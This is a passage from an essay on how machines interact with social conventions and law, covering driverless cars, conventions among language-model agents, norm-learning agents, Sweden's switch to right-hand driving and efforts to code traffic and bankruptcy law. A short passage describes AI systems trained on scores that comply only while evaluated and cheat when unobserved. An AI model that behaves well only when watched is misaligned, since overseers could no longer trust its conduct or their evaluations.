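A machine can change a convention even if it doesn't take part in it, because people respond to what they expect it to do. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares crossing a street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets, he says, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither, and its makers design it to avoid risks and obey the law. Once pedestrians know this, they can step out whenever the car has enough room to brake.

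Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 if she crosses at once and the car stops, loses 10,000 if it hits her, and gets 0 if she waits. If the car fails to stop with probability r, crossing is worth (1 − r) − 10,000r on average, which is better than waiting only if r is below 1/10,001, or about one in ten thousand. She should therefore wait if one human driver in a thousand would fail to stop, but cross if only one driverless car in a hundred thousand would. Legal priority affects her calculation only if it changes r.

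The driverless car is easy to exploit because it yields unconditionally. At a busy crossing, a human driver may let several people pass and then edge forward, so pedestrians have some reason to take turns with cars. A car that yields to every pedestrian gives them no such reason. Lewis's condition, that each party prefers to conform provided the others do, therefore protects people who follow a convention from those who only exploit it. Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where traffic barely moves and children play basketball in residential streets. He also suggests that driverless cars might cut in front of each other, each relying on the other to brake.

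These are predictions from a model, and the evidence from real streets is indirect. In an experiment reported in 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher, Wendy Ju and colleagues hid a driver in a costume that looked like a car seat, so that the car seemed to have nobody at the wheel. Pedestrians generally behaved as they would with any other car. But they were meeting such a car for the first time, whereas the pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model have had years to learn what it will do. Waymo's experience fits his argument better. The company made its cars more assertive because passive ones disrupted traffic. If other companies do the same, pedestrians will be less sure that a car will wait and may be less willing to step in front of it.

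Either way, engineers who train cars on recordings of human traffic risk making those recordings out of date. The recordings show pedestrians waiting at the kerb, but people may stop waiting if the cars become common.

### Conventions between language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether a convention can arise in a group with no people in it. Every agent in a group was a copy of the same language model. The researchers paired agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The researchers gave each agent a record of its last five encounters in its prompt, but didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

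Two agents that choose from ten letters at random match only one time in ten. Yet with three of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents had settled on a single letter by about round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement at a similar speed. The agents need only a simple strategy to reach agreement. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 repeated a successful letter more than 99 per cent of the time and switched after a failure about 97 per cent of the time.

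The letters were equally good, but groups chose some more often than others. Sometimes the individual agents caused this, as when groups that could use the whole alphabet always settled on A. But groups also favoured one letter when the agents showed no preference at the start. In 10,000 trials, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. By its third encounter it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Someone who tested one new agent would have found no bias and could not have predicted which letter the group would adopt.

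Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used one letter to groups that had agreed on the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent has been enough to overturn a convention. Here the required share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent figure came from groups of 48, where it amounts to one committed agent. Agents in those groups remembered three encounters instead of five, so the comparison between models is only rough. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

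In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these groups formed conventions spontaneously. When they described the game to 14 language models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy. The agents may therefore have been reproducing what they had learned from research on such games.

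In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that every model they asked thought the game had only two players. If each agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent that knows such games usually end in agreement also can't tell from that which letter will win. This is a good answer about the choice of letter, but the agents' readiness to coordinate may still come from their training. People bring earlier knowledge to conventions too. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach an equilibrium in coordination games.

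The agents were not parties to a convention in Lewis's full sense, because they did not know the population existed and so had no expectations about it. The prompt asked each agent which letter "Player 1" should choose. The researchers say this made each agent an outside observer, whose advice they treated as a move. Fenoglio adds that patterns like these become norms only if people treat them as norms. The experiment still shows that a group can reach a stable and arbitrary regularity without common knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how human conventions begin, since people differ from each other far more than copies of one model do.

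A fleet of cars that all run the same software is rather like a committed minority. Suppose every human driver in Pittsburgh lets the first left-turning car go, but driverless cars never do. In the earlier model of a junction, a driver should turn only if he is about 98 per cent certain that the other will wait. If driverless cars make up more than about 2 per cent of oncoming traffic, and he can't tell which they are, he should stop making the turn. The custom could then disappear even though nearly all drivers still observe it. It is more likely to survive if driverless cars are easy to recognise, as Waymo's are from the sensors on their roofs.

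### Agents that look for rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that are closer to Lewis's participants, because they assume from the start that the others may share a set of norms. The agents collect apples in a simulated world, beside a river that gradually gets dirty. One possible norm forbids entering someone else's territory for apples. Another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. When one agent acts against its own interests, an agent that sees this judges it more likely that some norm explains the behaviour.

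Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that taking a neighbour's apples is banned. It assumes that an agent near such an apple will leave it alone 90 per cent of the time if there is a ban, and 20 per cent of the time if there isn't. Each time the newcomer sees an agent leave an apple alone, it multiplies its odds of a ban by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

| What the newcomer has seen | Probability of a ban |
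|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One agent walks past | 19% |
| Two agents walk past | 52% |
| Three agents walk past | 83% |
| A fourth agent takes the apple | 37% |

These agents know what the others want, so they can infer that an action is banned when nobody does it. A newcomer who didn't know that apples were valuable would learn nothing from seeing agents walk past them.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents, and that agents with different initial beliefs could converge on the same norms. Assuming that norms are shared helps to make them shared. If an agent infers a ban that does not exist and obeys it, its behaviour becomes evidence of the ban for everyone else. Some human customs may have begun with a similar mistake. But the researchers gave their agents a language for describing possible norms, and could give them a motive by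 attaching a penalty to breaking any norm they believed in, whereas a child learning manners has to get both from somewhere else.

The agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) have no concept of a rule. They eat berries of 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect 100 steps later, when it cuts the value of every further berry to 1 point. The delay makes it very hard for an agent to discover which berry was responsible. In one version of the game, any agent that eats the poisonous berry then looks a different colour to the others. Whoever hits it with a "punishing beam" gains a net 15 points, and the offender loses 35, the value of almost nine berries. Another version adds a taboo on a harmless berry.

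The pointless taboo helped agents learn to punish offenders and avoid forbidden berries faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues had expected that more taboos would give the agents more opportunities to learn how to punish, a skill that also protects them from the poison. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, had already used simulations to argue that "silly rules" make groups more robust. The idea is that people can see every day whether their neighbours enforce rules about dress, which helps them judge whether those neighbours would enforce more important rules.

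Köster and colleagues also give a human example of a rule that works without anyone understanding it. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, but the cooks generally explain the practice only as a tradition. A cook who added the ash just to avoid her neighbours' disapproval would be equally well protected.

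However, the taboo on the harmless berry is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because without the risk of punishment each agent would do better to eat the berry whatever the others ate. The taboo was also built into the game, which marked every offender automatically, so the game does not show how a human group acquires such a rule or agrees that somebody has broken it.

An agent that avoids a berry only to avoid punishment has no reason to do so when nobody is close enough to punish it. *Norms at a Price* (2026) makes the related argument that training AI systems by scoring their behaviour tends to produce systems that comply when they are being evaluated. A car that keeps left to avoid collisions still has reason to do so when no inspector is watching, because an oncoming lorry is just as dangerous. But an agent that has learned to pay suppliers on time only because late payment lowered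 its score may, like Hume's sensible knave, pay late when it finds a supplier who never complains.

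## Can the rules be rewritten so that machines can follow them?

Legislators can replace an old convention with one that is easier to state, and ask both people and machines to follow it, instead of teaching machines the old one. Governments changed conventions for people long before self-driving cars existed. Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967 shows how much work this can take, even for a simple convention.

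### Five o'clock on a Sunday morning

In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided to switch anyway in May 1963, partly because cross-border traffic was growing fast and the neighbouring countries drove on the right. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* gives an American road official's account of what followed. The change cost over 600 million kronor, then about $120 million. Slightly more than half went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles, about 40 per cent on streets and traffic controls, and only about 5 per cent on information and training.

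The new rule fitted into one sentence, so most of the money went on changing things built around the old one. Buses, for example, had doors on the left, which would now face the middle of the road. Workers replaced or put up about 220,000 signs and altered about 800 traffic signals. They couldn't repaint every road overnight, so they painted the new markings in advance, in white instead of the usual yellow. Drivers had to obey the yellow lines until the change and the white ones afterwards.

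The planners decided not to train drivers beforehand. In simulations, people who practised on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than people who had never practised.

The whole country also had to change at once. If a share p of drivers keep right and drivers meet at random, a share 2p(1 − p) of meetings are dangerous because one driver keeps right and the other keeps left. If each Swedish driver had chosen a day during the year to switch, half of all meetings would have been dangerous when half the drivers had switched. The authorities instead stopped traffic for five hours in most of the country, so that p jumped from almost 0 to almost 1. Some danger remained, because the average driver went back to the left by mistake at least once. If one driver in a hundred is on the wrong side at any moment, about 2 per cent of meetings are dangerous. Temporary lower speed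 limits made such mistakes less serious.

Pedestrians adapted more slowly. Before the change, 70 per cent of them looked right before leaving the kerb and only 15 per cent looked left, where the nearest cars would come from afterwards. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings in the first days to remind them. Even so, at the end of October about twice as many pedestrians were looking the wrong way first as before the change.

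Popular Science reports 1,077 traffic deaths in Sweden in 1967, against 1,313 in 1965. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the switch to driving on the right, because only four months of 1967 came after it. Fatal accidents in the first two months were well below average, but people were driving slowly and carefully, and accident rates had returned to their old level by 1969. The change succeeded in that it caused no disaster and Swedes have driven on the right ever since.

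The switch to driving on the right worked because nobody gained by staying on the left once the others had moved. The authorities had to make every driver expect the rest to switch, and after that drivers largely followed the rule without enforcement. A government that announced an end to late payment could not rely on this, because a large customer would still gain by paying late the next day.

Self-driving cars trained on recordings would have struggled with Sweden's switch to driving on the right, because there were no recordings of Swedes doing so. Engineers could have mirrored the old recordings, but the pedestrians in them would then have looked left first, while many real pedestrians were still looking right first.

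### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

Most laws are longer than "keep right", and somebody has to turn them into code. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched 15 teams turn a short extract from American bankruptcy law into code. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. Each team had up to five hours to write a program that asks users about their debts and tells them whether the extract applies to those debts.

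The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. They include debts for fraud, family support such as alimony, and certain education debts, unless repaying the education debt would cause "undue hardship". A person may have several of these debts, and a court considers each one separately. A correct program therefore has this form:

```
if fraud debt:      give advice about it
if support debt:    give advice about it
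if education debt:  give advice about it
```

Several teams wrote something closer to this:

```
if fraud debt:                 give advice about it and stop
otherwise, if support debt:    give advice about it and stop
otherwise, if education debt:  give advice about it
```

A person can have these three kinds of debt in seven combinations. The faulty version gives complete advice to people with only one kind of debt, but incomplete advice for the four combinations of two or more kinds. A programmer who tested one kind at a time would miss the fault.

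Only two of the 15 programs dealt with the three debts correctly, one from each type of team. Some computer scientists thought the extract let a fraudster escape his debts by taking out a student loan, though one of them remarked that this didn't seem right. The law students mostly understood the extract, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave their partners left out what to do about people with several debts. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program's files worked and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code.

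None of the teams without a lawyer noticed that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six of them asked users whether it applied to them, and two borrowed a definition from disability law. All the law students recognised the ambiguity, and five of the six resolved it by making the test stricter than the courts do. Most courts ask whether the borrower can maintain a "minimal standard of living". Many of the students replaced this with the federal poverty line, although judges had cancelled the loans of people who lived above it. They wanted a boundary that a computer could apply, but that does not explain why they chose a harsh one, since an income of twice the poverty line would have been just as easy to program.

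The participants did not recognise the errors in their programs. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their program to decide real cases, but none of the six law students was.

The participants were students working for an afternoon with no outside review, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies that refine a product over many years. With only six mixed teams, the study is also too small to show that adding a lawyer makes no difference. Still, it shows that a precise rule can go wrong in translation as easily as a vague one, much as the 52 programmers disagreed about a speed limit.

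Programming languages designed for legislation may help. Denis Merigoux and colleagues introduced one, Catala, in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the code for each article beside its text, so that either can check the code against the law. Catala lets an exception override a general rule, so the two can stay in separate articles, as they do in the statute. When the team used it on the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official program. But they had deliberately chosen laws that describe a calculation. Catala can record that undue hardship is an exception, but the programmer still has to supply a test for what counts as undue hardship.

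### A traffic code for machines

A legislature could write its traffic code in such a language from the start. This would be a bigger change than it sounds, as McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) explain in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, because road law has long consisted of two sets of rules. Manufacturers must follow precise technical rules, for instance about brakes, which are fairly easy to formalise. The rules for drivers, such as the duty to use the brakes with due care and attention, are vaguer. A driverless car's manufacturer takes over the driver's decisions, so it needs the vague rules in a form engineers can implement.

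Translating those rules word for word would produce some odd results. Under Rule 161 of the British Highway Code, drivers should use all their mirrors effectively throughout the journey. A car with sensors on every side doesn't need mirrors, so the rule should instead be about detecting what is behind and beside the car. Drivers must also make sure that children wear seat belts. If there is no driver, the car could be designed not to move until every belt is fastened, or the duty could pass to an adult passenger. The existing rule doesn't specify which, so Parliament would have to decide.

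McLachlan and colleagues turned British road rules into structured English and then into true-or-false logic, and used 23 of the rules to examine the driving systems of three existing cars. They want engineers to consult the formal rules while designing a car, instead of having the car reason about law in traffic, which they think would be too slow for split-second decisions.

Local facts are the easiest part of a traffic code to rewrite for machines. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require local authorities to supply their speed limits, road closures and similar restrictions as digital data. A car can then look up a limit instead of reading a sign that may be hidden. The act takes a different approach to the driving itself.

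### Careful and competent drivers

The act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The law thus describes a kind of driver and leaves officials to work out what such a driver would do.

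The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, published on 17 June. Under these principles, self-driving vehicles should, among other things, obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather and behave in ways that other road users understand. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), which summarises a minister's letter, gives late 2027 as the completion date for the whole framework.

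Careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The draft also requires any data from human drivers to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow the traffic rules. A company therefore could not defend a rolling stop by showing that most people do it. However, the principles can conflict. A self-driving car that ignores a courteous flash of headlights obeys the Highway Code but may confuse the driver who flashed.

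Some people who responded to the government wanted a number instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department answered that early fleets would be too small to provide enough evidence. A rough calculation for deaths supports this. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads, in some 330 billion vehicle miles, which is about one death per 200 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average would have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of driving 600 million miles without a death. A company would need about that many miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars had a lower death rate than average. Injuries are more common, so a comparison based on them would need fewer miles, but a company applying for permission has driven few.

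Officials therefore plan to judge how automated vehicles behave. The British driving test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework for these vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess cars that keep themselves in lane, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In both countries, people who have spent years judging learners would use their tacit knowledge to judge machines.

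### Germany and the United Nations

German law refers more directly to the existing rules. Under an act that came into force in July 2021, a driverless car must be able to obey the traffic rules for drivers without human help. If it can't continue without breaking one, it must put itself in a safe state, normally by stopping, and suggest possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who can approve one. For example, a car that comes up behind a lorry parked beside a solid line may pass if its software includes the courts' exception for parked vehicles. Otherwise it must stop, and a supervisor decides whether it may pass. Germany can therefore allow driverless cars on the road before anyone has found every unwritten exception, provided that supervisors respond faster than Waymo's staff did during the San Francisco power cut.

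International rules are moving closer to the British standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on 24 June 2026 requiring driverless systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the same approach in a related draft, which sets no single performance measure that every system must meet.

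Reports differ on when the regulation takes effect. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) said in July that it would take effect in about a month, while the Department for Transport expected early 2027. The later date is more likely because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

### Who decides what "careful" means

Suppose a self-driving car in Leeds pulls out after another driver flashes his headlights, and the two cars collide. Under a 2018 British act, the self-driving car's insurer pays the people the car injures, and they don't have to prove that the car drove carelessly. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and a court may have to decide whether the car was defective.

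The 2024 act deals with the car's permission to drive. The Secretary of State decides whether a type of vehicle passes the self-driving test, and must have "particular regard" to the safety principles. For this purpose, a vehicle travels legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic offence is acceptably low. After the crash in Leeds, a regulator could investigate and impose a penalty, and the company could appeal to a tribunal. Over time, such decisions would give "careful and competent" a more definite meaning, as German judgments did for the solid line.

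In Germany, a federal agency approves the vehicle, and the company can challenge the decision in the administrative courts. The United Nations has no court for these disputes. National authorities apply the UN regulation and generally accept each other's approvals, so the Dutch idea of a careful driver may affect cars in other countries.

With a machine-readable code, the programmer would have decided the Leeds case in advance by specifying what the car should do when someone flashes their headlights. That would be acceptable if Parliament had debated that line of code. But if a contractor's employee had chosen it in a hurry, the dispute would be about whether he had the right to make that choice.

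### The price of writing it down

This transfer of power is one of the main objections to putting law into code. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that automation shifts responsibility from judges and officials to the programmers of their replacements, and that these programmers must then explain their decisions. He imagines a red-light camera that takes a fine straight from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. This removes the risk of a biased judge, but it also prevents a driver from explaining that he moved forward to let an ambulance pass. Pasquale accepts some automation, such as a chatbot that issues fishing licences.

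As an example of a programmer's power, Escher and colleagues mention a Colorado benefits system that asked food assistance applicants whether they were beggars, a word that appeared nowhere in the law. A vague standard also gives power to the examiner who decides what is careful, and he may be wrong or inconsistent. But he usually decides one case at a time, whereas a faulty line of code affects every applicant until somebody finds it.

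Companies can exploit precise rules. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Similarly, a maker of self-driving cars that knew exactly which manoeuvres would be tested could tune its cars to them. The company would find it harder to prepare for an examiner who may judge anything the car does.

Explicit rules can also become expensive to change. Swedish officials estimated that changing sides of the road would have cost 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959. The cost later rose to 600 million, partly because of inflation and partly because Sweden had far more cars, roads and signs by then. Software is cheaper to alter than bus doors, but if thousands of companies have built products on a formal traffic code, a legislature may hesitate to amend it even after driving habits have changed.

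Explicit rules do have advantages. A manufacturer can test its car against a written rule before launch, and other drivers can learn what the car will do. Written rules can also replace unfair customs, like the one in the imaginary town where expensive cars always go first.

People can also contest a rule more easily if they can see it. A debtor's lawyer who found the poverty line in a published program could cite judgments that contradict it, whereas an official who privately used the same threshold might never reveal it. This advantage disappears if the program is secret, as many are, or if nobody affected can get legal help.

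### Which conventions to rewrite

Sweden's success depended on features that other conventions share to different degrees.

| Convention | Do people mainly want to match each other? | Can a machine detect what matters? | Can everyone switch together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Yes | Yes | Yes, on an announced date |
| Which bank event counts as payment | Largely, if they know in advance | Yes, if the banks record it | Yes, in new contracts |
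| First left-turning car goes first in Pittsburgh | Largely | Only partly, since it depends on the oncoming driver's intentions | Yes, with new signals |
| Tolerating late payment | No, large customers gain from it | Dates yes, tolerance no | Unlikely |
| Iranian ritual politeness | No, the offer also expresses respect | Only with difficulty | No |

After the rule about which side of the road to drive on, payment deadlines are the best candidate for rewriting. The European Union requires payment systems to define when an order becomes final, and two firms can do something similar for debts between them by adding a sentence to their contract. A mistake about a date also usually causes financial loss rather than death, so people can try a rule and correct it if it is badly written.

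Changing the junction would be a better way to handle the Pittsburgh left than describing the custom in code. The city could install a green arrow that lets left-turning cars go for a few seconds while oncoming traffic has a red light. Drivers would no longer have to guess whether the oncoming car will wait, and neither visitors nor machines would need to know the custom. The arrow would cost money, and without a sensor it would waste a few seconds whenever nobody wanted to turn.

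Rewriting the rules would work badly for taarof, the Iranian ritual in which a taxi driver may refuse his fare. Suppose a law said that the driver's offer of a free ride counted as sincere only after the passenger had insisted on paying three times. Drivers who wanted to be polite would soon learn to stop at two refusals, and everyone would know that these meant nothing. A taxi app can avoid the question by charging the passenger before the ride, but then the driver can no longer perform the ritual.
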